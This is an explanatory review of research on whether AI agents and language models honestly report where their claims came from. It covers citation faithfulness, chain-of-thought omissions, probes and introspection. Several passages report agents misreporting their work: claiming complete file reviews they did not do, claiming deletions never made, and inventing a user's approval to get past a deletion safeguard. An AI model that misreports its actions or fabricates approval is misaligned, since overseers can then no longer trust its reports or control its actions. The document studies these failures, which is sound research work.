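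In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B further on a set of cybersecurity documents to control what was in the weights. They used 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that set and three from documents left out of the training. After training, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downward. TokenShapley's scores changed little, but none of the four methods ranked the passages consistently. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means the same order.

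Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to guess whether a passage's content was in the weights. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so a low score may mean that a passage was either irrelevant or redundant. However, the test's labels only record which passages were in the training set, and a language model can have a fact in its weights and still take it from the passage.

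Changing the document is more informative than removing it, because the edited document then conflicts with the model's weights. Abbas and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5 on questions about facts in Wikipedia. They counted an answer as coming from memory if it kept the original date after the document was edited. The share of such answers was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters), and 15.7% for Llama. These models are small by current standards, and the study did not test whether the share keeps rising in larger ones.

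These rates also depend on how far the edit moved the date. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The original answers were the same each time, so where they came from cannot have varied with the size of the edit. The test measures which source the model follows when the passage and the weights conflict, and the model follows the passage less often when the date is implausible. When the two agree, as they usually do, the test can't show which one produced the answer.

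This model switched to the edited date for 191 of the 220 claims that it could also produce without any passages. Having a fact in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the model answered from them. This undermined the best automatic detector in the study, which compares the probabilities for the disputed date with and without the passages and mostly detects whether the fact is in the weights. At best, 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. Another approach is to train classifiers on the model's internal activity. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these classifiers attribute 87.1% of answers to the passage when either the passage or the weights alone would be enough.

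### Citations that do not reflect what the model used

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. "Post-rationalization" is their term for settling on an answer first and then finding a document that fits. To test for it, they took words for which Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite, had given a citation and pasted them into other documents. The model then cited 12% of the random documents and 57% of the relevant documents it had previously left uncited.

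Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and three search agents trained from it. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on web pages, when the altered passage had not previously been cited.

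The study also included a control without the planted words, which shows why the fifth step of the counterfactual test matters. When words were planted in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited 79% to 90% of those passages. Without the planted words, it cited all of them. The first result alone would have looked like strong evidence of post-rationalization.

Training the three search agents with rewards for correct answers did not make their citations more faithful. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. However, it gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searching, so it provides little evidence about citations to pages that an agent chose to look up.

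Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The test supports only the narrower claim that a few matching words can decide which passage is cited. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and then picked the wrong citation number.

There is some evidence that answering and citing are partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activity from one run into the other. The model's decision to cite relied heavily on whether the entity named in the question also appeared in the document. They restored more than 90% of missing citations by amplifying the components involved, with almost no effect on the answers. They studied one small model and mainly used questions about single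 facts.

An answer from memory can look as well sourced as one from a passage. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as claims from the passages. A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim could not distinguish the two kinds of claim, though it should have been able to, because the edited passages gave a different date from the answer. The study attributes the failure to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That does not explain the result in this test, but it does apply to ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory agree and even a perfect check of support would find nothing wrong.

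Research agents make further mistakes because the text passes through several steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. For each sampled sentence, a language model looked for supporting text in the agent's inputs, then checked whether that text had citations and whether the sentence kept them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its inputs did not fully support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

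One of Hirsch and colleagues' error types is "uncited input reliance", but their method checks only whether an input supports a claim, not whether it influenced the claim. If the agent wrote a sentence from its weights and the same fact was in an uncited note, the method would count the sentence as relying on the note. Only a rerun with an altered note could show otherwise. This may not matter much for repairing citations. When they told the agent to avoid uncited information and gave it source excerpts instead of another agent's notes, the share of claims that their citations supported rose by 5%.

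### Reasoning text that omits what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reports what influenced the answer, researchers usually plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer switches to B, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The test thus compares a record of influence inferred from the change in answer with one declared in the reasoning.

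*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also reports that, across 12 open-weight reasoning models, words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would usually miss the hint's role. Both percentages come from keyword matching, a crude method. *Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much the grading method matters. A language model judged 69.7% of cases faithful, while a pipeline that combined keyword patterns with another model gave 82.6%.

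*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) distinguishes mentioning a hint from being influenced by it. The reasoning might mention the professor only in a final check, after the hint had no effect on the earlier steps. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful account to include every important route to the answer, so an accurate account that omits one fails. The stricter standard seems right for tracing sources. If a memory note led to the 55, reasoning that discusses only seasonal patterns leaves out what an auditor most needs to find.

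A better test would also show where in the reasoning the hint takes effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) does this by regenerating the reasoning from different points and comparing the resulting answers. This can distinguish a hint that changes one early step from a slight bias that builds up without being evident in any sentence.

A model's reasoning can also omit the influence of the model's own view of a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined reasoning from three language models on tasks that required them to follow a source. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81.3%. GPT-4o's main failure was to discuss the document's structure and then depart from its content without saying so. Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation before overriding it. A reader who sees Claude's reasoning and knows what the task was can at least question that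 argument.

### When an unfaithful citation is good enough

People often remember a fact and look up a reference for it later, which doesn't make the reference worthless. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they write that a passage which did not produce a claim lacks "confirmatory power". A reading of 48 from station B is equally good evidence about the river however the agent arrived at 48. A correct citation is usually enough for someone who can open the source and wants to know whether a particular claim is true.

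The exception is an agent that looks only for sources that agree with it. Suppose two web pages give the nitrate level at station B as 48 and three give it as 43. An agent that has already settled on 48 cites one of the first two. That page supports the claim, but the reader doesn't learn that most of the pages give 43. To guard against this, a reviewer needs to see what else the agent retrieved, which the software can record whether or not the citation is faithful.

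Influence matters more when the reader wants to know how the agent will behave next time. An agent that takes 48 from an old note and cites today's matching reading gives a correct answer today, but will keep reporting 48 after the river changes. Influence also matters for finding the cause of an error or an attack, because a false memory note or a planted instruction may not appear in any citation. In fields such as law and medicine, a reader may be unable to judge whether a complex document supports a claim, so Wallat and colleagues argue that trust has to rest partly on how the system used the document.

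The water authority could therefore accept this month's forecast after checking each figure against its source. Before relying on the agent every month, the authority should also change a few readings in a test copy of the database and see whether the forecast changes with them.

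## Whether language models can say where a claim came from

Rerunning an agent with altered readings takes time, so the water authority might prefer to ask the agent where each figure came from or have it label the figures as it writes. Either method produces a declared record. The record's value depends on whether a language model can distinguish what it read from what it made up, and whether it reports the difference.

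### Source monitoring in people

Psychologists use the term source monitoring for judging where a memory came from. Reality monitoring is one part of this, telling what one perceived from what one imagined. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye argued in 1981 that people do this using the qualities of the memory. Memories of things perceived tend to contain more detail about sensations and the setting, while memories of things imagined tend to contain more of the thinking that produced them.

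In a standard experiment, participants see some word pairs in full, such as "bread" and "butter". For other pairs, they see only the first word and think of the second themselves. Later the experimenter shows them the first word of each pair and asks whether they saw the second word or came up with it. People do much better than chance but make many errors, and they tend to mistake imagined words for words they saw.

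The nitrate agent would make the same mistake if it assumed a value of 55 for station C and then reported it as today's reading. But finding the source should be easier for the agent than for a person, because the database's replies are usually still in the context window, where the language model can check them.

### The word-pair task with language models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave the word-pair task to six language models that anyone can download. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4.

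The team used three conversation layouts. In the one-reply layout, the model received a pair and gave four answers at once: the second word, how closely the two words were related, whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and its confidence from 1 to 6. In the four-turn layout, it answered the same questions one at a time. In the delayed layout, it first completed 10 or 20 pairs, then saw only the first word of each and judged the source of the second.

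Without the delay, every model recognised 100% of its own words. This was an easy test, because the prompt with the blank was only a few lines earlier. Most models also leaned towards answering "internal", and always giving that answer would score 100% on these words. In the four-turn layout, the smaller standard Gemma model recognised only 47.9% of the supplied words.

Some errors began when the model copied the supplied words, before it identified their sources. In the one-reply layout, the same Gemma model miscopied 63.2% of them. When a model replaces a supplied word with one of its own, "internal" is arguably the right answer for the word it wrote. But miscopying doesn't explain all the errors. In the four-turn layout, this model miscopied only 10.4% of the supplied words, yet it identified the source of just 53.5% of the words it copied correctly.

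The delay made all the models less accurate, especially on their own words.

| Delayed layout | Supplied words | Model's own words | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

Without feedback, the models attributed 76% of the user's words to the user, but also 62% of their own, where guessing would give 50% for each. They mostly answered "external" for both. People have the same tendency. An agent that made this error would report its own assumptions as information it had received, which is more harmful than the opposite error.

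The averages hide one much better model. To separate skill from a preference for one answer, Ranjan and colleagues calculated

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of its own words that the model calls its own, *F* is the share of supplied words that it calls its own, and *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the sources apart. Most models were close to 0 without feedback, but Llama 3.3 reached 2.01 with 10 pairs and 1.62 with 20. A judge with no preference for either answer and a *d*′ of 2 would be right about 84% of the time.

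In half of the delayed runs, the model received feedback after each answer on whether the answer was right and what the correct source was. Feedback shifted answers from "external" to "internal" without improving average performance. Llama 3.3 improved slightly with 10 pairs, to a *d*′ of 2.28. The smaller standard Gemma model fell to −0.95, meaning it tended to give the opposite of the right answer. Feedback also made the models miscopy more of the supplied words.

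Asking one of these models how sure it was about a source would tell a user almost nothing about whether its answer was right. In the delayed runs, the models' average confidence differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale between correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers had slightly higher confidence without feedback and slightly lower confidence with it. The ratings depended far more on which model gave them than on whether the answer was correct.

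The set-up may have caused some of the failures. The team used the default context length in Ollama, the program that ran the models. If a conversation was longer than that limit, the earliest pairs would have dropped out of the prompt and the model could only have guessed about them. The instructions for the delayed test were also hard to follow. Llama 3.3's scores suggest that neither problem made the task impossible.

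All six models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how many parameters a model uses at once, because Llama 4, which uses only part of its network for each token, often did no better than smaller models, but one such model is not enough to establish this. They also tested only single words, so the results may not carry over to documents or database readings. *The Attribution Blind Spot*, a 2026 paper, applies the idea of reality monitoring to a model's internal activity instead of its answers.

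### Reports of actions that never happened

An agent can also misreport what it did. If it writes "I queried station C," the trace of the run shows whether it did. False reports of actions are therefore easier to count than mistakes about where an idea came from.

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to take actions it never took. OpenAI attributed such claims to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts during training. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

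Newer models still make false claims of this kind. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve of them on five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files for a job fitted in the context window. Software recorded which files the agent opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. A language model then compared this record with the agent's report.

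In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Skipping files is not dishonest if the agent mentions it, but agents did so in only 19.6% of these incomplete reviews. In another 52.8%, they explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in 27.5% they didn't mention the unopened files. Counted together as misleading, these last two groups made up from 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it didn't mention the unopened files in two thirds of its incomplete reviews.

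Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to hand work to sub-agents led to more complete reviews. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% did not disclose the gap, depending on the model.

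These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives much lower figures for a related measure. An automatic classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. In environments shared by several models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

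For Claude Fable 5, the rate across all its training environments was 0.20%, yet it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 100 runs for Smyth and colleagues. These figures can both be right because Anthropic's classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and its total includes episodes in which the model finished the work and had nothing to misreport. Users will see false reports more often if more of their tasks are long or tedious enough for the agent to skip part of the work.

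*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed users' reports of agent failures. Of these, 10.3% described an agent misreporting its actions, and only 0.8% described it misrepresenting its references. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often either happens. Users may also find it easier to notice that a file hasn't changed than that a citation doesn't support a claim.

Some false reports are inferences that the agent states as observations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a branch and reported "Done". The agent had taken all of those steps, but the request it was meant to update followed a different branch, so the push did not update it. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the false claims in that study.

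Agents also report things that did not happen in the run. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of Gmail queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Anthropic describes a case where Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion and quoted words that the user had never written. This resembles the error in the word-pair task, since the model attributed its own words to the user. But the model may not have been confused, because the deletion would have freed computing power that its experiment needed. Anthropic's monitoring found workarounds like this in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

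The software around the language model can also contribute to fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong answers from 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. Among the proprietary models, the software carried out no tool calls in 469 of these runs. In 462 of those, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the software prioritized the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start.

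In the nitrate example, a model making this error would write a query for station C and then, without waiting for the reply, write a value that seems likely. The interface made a large difference, with Qwen2.5-14B issuing tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling format. Developers can prevent this particular error without retraining by stopping the model's output at the tool call.

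Ordinary benchmarks often miss such errors. As *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out, an invented value and an honest report that the tool failed get the same score if the benchmark marks both as wrong answers. Sometimes the invented result is even correct. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that a task required and checked 100 cases in which agents succeeded anyway. In 91 of them, the agent had written the answer without calling any of the required tools, possibly because the language model had memorised it. (Numbers in scientific papers raise a further problem, which *Beyond fabrication* (2026) calls misattribution: the agent did produce the number, but for a different experiment, metric or run.)

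The remedy depends on whether an agent has lost track of what it did or has the information and reports something else. Smyth and colleagues did not ask the agents afterwards which files they had opened, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If they had just lost track, false claims should have been more common among agents that had only a few files left to read. Anthropic also reports signs of "knowing fabrication" in the internal activity of Mythos 5.1. At least some of the problem therefore seems to come from what training rewards.

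### Training an agent to cite its tool calls

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to name a source for every sentence as it writes. The agent answers questions about images using seven tools, including a text reader, a search engine and a calculator. Every tool call has an identifier, such as OCR_1 or Calculator_2. With each sentence, the agent gives the identifier, the part of the tool's output that supports the sentence, and whether the sentence is a quotation, a compression (a faithful summary) or an inference from that output.

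To make training examples, the team took existing runs with known answers and had a language model write a short response with links for each run. They then removed each cited piece of evidence and discarded the example if the answer and links stayed the same. After further checks by another language model, 14,183 of 23,655 examples remained.

The agent's language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, first learned to imitate these examples. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it made several attempts at each question and training favoured the attempts with higher rewards. The reward was

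*R* = *R*(answer) × *R*(trace) × (1 + 0.5 × *R*(cite))

*R*(answer) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *R*(trace) is 1 only if every sentence has a link and every link passes three checks: the tool call took place, the cited evidence is in its output, and the stated relation is reasonable. *R*(cite) is the share of tool calls that the valid links cite. A correct answer with sound links to three of its four tool calls earns a reward of 1.375, but one bad link reduces it to 0. During training, the tokens that produced each cited tool call also get a smaller bonus.

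The test set had 2,550 questions. In the table, an answer is traceable if all its links pass the checks. Link F1 combines the share of the agent's links that are correct with the share of reference links that the agent found.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | Traceable | Link F1 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | – | – | 5,580 |
| Imitation of tool use, no links | 70.9% | – | – | 4,949 |
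| Imitation of answers with links | 73.6% | 77.5% | 70.7% | 4,034 |
| Links and reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 93.6% | 90.5% | 3,486 |
| The same without *R*(trace) | 74.6% | 91.7% | 82.8% | 3,839 |
| The same without *R*(cite) | 75.1% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 4,251 |

Yu and colleagues' final agent scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the same Qwen model trained on tool use alone. This gap may partly reflect reinforcement learning in general, since none of the runs rewarded only correct answers. Yu and colleagues emphasise the agent's 23.8-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best proprietary model they tested, but that comparison is less fair because Gemini had no training on these tasks.

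Removing *R*(trace), the strict check on links, lowered the share of traceable answers only from 93.6% to 91.7%, so most of the rise from 77.5% did not depend on it. The score for matching the reference links fell more, from 90.5% to 82.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which answers were traceable, so the traceability figures include its mistakes.

### Whether better training would be enough

The case for relying on trained self-report is that the evidence is usually in the prompt. To write OCR_1 beside a sentence, a language model only needs to find the right tool result, not understand its own computation. The TRACER results show that even a small model can learn to do this well. Software can then catch the crudest errors by checking that the tool call took place and that its output contains the quoted text. Anthropic's newer models also make false reports less often, which suggests that self-reports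 can improve, although the system card does not isolate the cause.

Critics can reply that training teaches a model to write labels that a checker accepts, whether or not they describe what happened. TRACER's training examples are open to this objection because the language model that wrote the links was given the correct answer and the finished run, so it could pick whatever evidence would justify the answer. The trained agent could likewise answer from its weights and then pick evidence to justify the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, and its links would still pass every check.

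Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prove that the model used the cited evidence. They came closest to testing this when they removed evidence, but they did that to filter the training examples, not to test the trained agent's own answers. Khan and Bhuyan moved a citation to the wrong article by planting a few words, which shows that a model's citations can follow a superficial match. They tested a different model without TRACER's training, so their result makes the same problem plausible in TRACER but does not show that it occurs there.

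OpenAI has tried to train models to admit failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work and found that 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading. The training was clearly not enough for these tasks, though we can't tell how much it helped without a version of GPT-5.6 that lacked it.

TRACER's format also has no way to record an assumption, because every sentence must cite a tool call. An agent that wrote "station C is offline, so I assumed 55" could cite the error message for the first half, but no tool result would support the assumption that nothing had changed. If it wrote "station C is at 55" and cited last month's record as a quotation, the number would match and a careless judge might accept the citation. *R*(cite) also penalizes a tool call made to double-check a figure unless a sentence cites that call.

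The final TRACER agent made an average of 1.4 tool calls per question, while other agents may make hundreds in a run. It may become worse at linking sentences to sources over longer runs, just as the models in the word-pair task did much worse after a delay. Applying the counterfactual test to the trained agent in runs with hundreds of calls would be more informative.

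## What a language model's internal activity shows about its sources

Software could check where an agent says it got a figure if the language model's internal activity differed reliably between figures it had read and figures it had recalled or made up. Several groups have looked for such differences, mostly in small models whose weights anyone can download.

### What a linear probe can prove

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe takes the numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ from one hidden state and calculates

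*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*)

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so *p* might be the probability that the model answered from memory. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from answers whose source they already know. They then adjust *b* and the weights *w*, but not the language model itself, until *p* matches those sources as closely as possible. Finally, they test the probe on new answers.

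If the probe does well on new answers, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the source. That information may come from the wording of the question, which also shapes the hidden states, so researchers train another classifier on the text alone and compare scores. A good probe score also doesn't show that the language model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to edit the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

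### Answers from a passage and answers from memory

To train such a probe, researchers need to be sure which source the model used. Earlier work gave models passages that contradicted their memory and inferred the source from the answer. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer instead built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which each answer has only one available source:

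1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini choose up to three names from each passage, such as a person or a place.
2. They tested in three ways whether the language model under study could supply each name from memory. One success was enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knew the name, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If not, they left the name in and removed a different one, so the model had to read it.
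4. They added an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called", let the model complete it, and saved the hidden states.

The next test measured how well the probes distinguished names the model recalled from names it had read. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to both sources and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

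| What the classifier used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the passage only (better of two methods) | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Last layer, first generated token | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.835 |
| Weighted mix of layers, first generated token | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Weighted mix of layers, last token of the name | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| The same, with a small neural network as the probe | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.949 |

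The wording reveals part of the answer, but the hidden states add a lot. The probes relied most on the middle layers and those just above them. For the first generated token, the probes' weights peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. Scores were higher at the last token of the name, but the first token is better evidence because by the end of the name the probe may be responding to the name itself.

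Without further training, the probe that mixes layers at the first token identified the source of 92% to over 99% of answers on two other question sets, SQuAD and WebQuestions. However, a probe could have scored 100% on this test just by detecting whether a passage was present, because every SQuAD question came with a passage that the model needed and no WebQuestions question came with one.

Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When they used supposedly unrelated passages that contained the right answer, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72% and the neural network's to 54%, close to guessing. They did not check that these passages were unrelated to the questions, so the model may have copied some of the answers from them.

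Models made more mistakes when they used the wrong source. Errors were up to 70% more common when a model had the answer in memory but drew on an irrelevant passage, and about 30% more common when it needed the passage but drew on memory. These are correlations, and they rely on the probe's classification of which source the model used. Models also gave many wrong answers when they used the right source.

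This kind of probe costs little. Extending the dataset to another model cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini use and took up to ten hours on one graphics processor. But each language model needs its own probe, and whoever runs it needs access to the model's hidden states. The tests covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual answers. Brink and colleagues say the method struggles with more natural text, where an answer may not contain a clear name.

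This probe would not be enough for the nitrate agent. AttriWiki deliberately leaves out numbers, quantities and exact dates, so the probe was not trained on anything like a reading of 48. Even a perfect version would attribute the 55 for station C to the context, because the agent did read that value in the database. The value was last month's, and the agent had no support for treating it as current. The probe has no category for that step or for the mean of 49, which the agent calculated.

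### Partly separate routes for memory and context

Probes may be able to distinguish the two sources because recalling a fact from the weights and copying one from the prompt depend on partly different components. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* traced facts through the layers and found that different sets of heads carry facts from the prompt and facts from the weights. When the prompt and the weights conflict, traces of both facts persist across the layers.

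Other studies found broadly similar results. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looked at models with several different designs, and all but one used different heads for the two kinds of task. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that a model uses the same circuit (a set of components that work together) for most questions with the answer in the prompt, and that the circuits for recalled answers vary somewhat more.

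The two routes also interact. According to *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), when a prompt names something in text, the model's early layers attend to the retrieved passage, and this suppresses later components that would otherwise recall facts about the named thing. Blocking that attention shifted answers strongly towards the model's memory.

However, this separation is incomplete. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that some of the most influential heads contribute to memory and context at the same time. Developers therefore can't expect to turn off a model's memory by removing a few heads.

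Disabling a small group of neurons also had little effect on whether a model answered from memory or from the prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, disabled 12 last-layer neurons that appear to suppress copying from the prompt in Phi-1.5, a small model. Only 0.4% of the answers from memory changed to match the prompt, compared with 0.2% when they disabled random neurons. This change was more common, at 2.5%, among answers that had matched neither source.

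### The model's own messages and other people's

An agent also has to distinguish what it wrote from what it received. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the hidden states of 25 models. In 13 of them, the hidden states for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. When asked who had written the message, seven of these 13 models recognised their own, and none of the other 12 did. The hidden states of the other six of the 13 contained the information, but their answers did not reflect it, so a successful probe is not enough to show that a model uses the information when it answers.

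The team then edited the hidden states of the model's own message, replacing their values along eight directions per layer with the values from the user version. In all seven tests, on six models, the share of answers in which the model claimed to have written the message fell to 7% or less. The opposite edit led models to claim a user's message, though the size of this effect varied widely. Models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about arithmetic and the message's content. These results are much stronger evidence that a model uses an internal mark of source than a probe score is.

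However, the mark depends on the label the software gives a message, not on who wrote it. If software put a user's figure in an assistant message, these models would probably treat the figure as their own. The mark also doesn't show whether the agent read, assumed or inferred what it wrote.

### Two linked copies of a model

Even that mark can fail when models share internal activity directly. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Some multi-agent systems pass this cache from one agent to another instead of sending text. In *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026), two copies of a model each read a private card about choosing a delivery service. For example, one card set fastest delivery as the priority, and the other set highest reliability. Only the sender's card mentioned a Thursday surcharge. The receiver then read the sender's cache alongside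 its own.

The receiver gave the right surcharge every time, so the sender's information had arrived. But in about half of its answers, it also reported the sender's priority as the one on its own card. The table shows the share of answers that named the sender's priority, across 600 episodes per model for each cache set-up.

| How the sender's information arrived | Question to the receiver | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
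|---|---|---|---|
| Cache laid over the receiver's own text | Which priority were you assigned? | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache placed in front of that text | Which priority were you assigned? | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Cache laid over the receiver's own text | Which priority are you using now? | 48.4% | 49.5% |
| Cache placed in front of that text | Which priority are you using now? | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Signed text message | Which priority were you assigned? | 0% | 0% |

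A cache records each token's position but not its owner. In the overlapping layout, both cards occupy the same positions, and only the sender's name in the text distinguishes them. The models hardly used the name. Xu would expect an error rate of about half from a receiver that ignored who owned which priority.

Moving the cache in front of the receiver's text gave the cards separate positions, which nearly eliminated the error in Qwen. Qwen's attention to the sender's cache fell only slightly, so it was not simply ignoring the cache. Llama also stopped naming the sender's priority as the one it was using, but still named it as the one it had been assigned. Xu could not explain this difference.

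The move did not help Qwen tell which priority belonged to whom. When Xu asked which priority the sender had been assigned, Qwen's correct answers fell from 17.3% to 12.8%, and Llama's from 41.0% to 31.5%. Qwen also could not reliably report whether an inserted memory was someone else's. With the sender's cache counting double, it said in 96.1% of answers that someone else's memory had been inserted, but it said the same in 93.9% of answers when the inserted memory was a copy of its own.

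Xu recommends tracking the source of a cache outside the model. Both models are small and the task is artificial. Agents that exchanged signed text avoided the error completely, so the result mainly concerns developers who want to replace text messages with shared caches.

### Whether a model can report on its own activity

Even if a language model's activity contains a signal about its sources, the model may not be able to report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, that tested whether Claude models could notice a change to their own activity. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity on a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity on similar requests about other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity, told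 the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. It could also sometimes name the injected word while correctly copying an unrelated sentence, so it was not simply treating the injection as text in the prompt.

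Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on tracing sources. He put an out-of-place word in the assistant's reply and then asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for that word into the model's activity before the reply, the model was more likely to call the word intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern for a different word, or injecting the right pattern after the reply, did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to check a word against its earlier activity to decide whether the word was its own, so changing that activity can lead it to the wrong answer.

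Other groups have repeated the injection experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, but neither named the right word in more than 14% of trials. When Qwen named a wrong word, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected word was. Injection also caused some absurd answers. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

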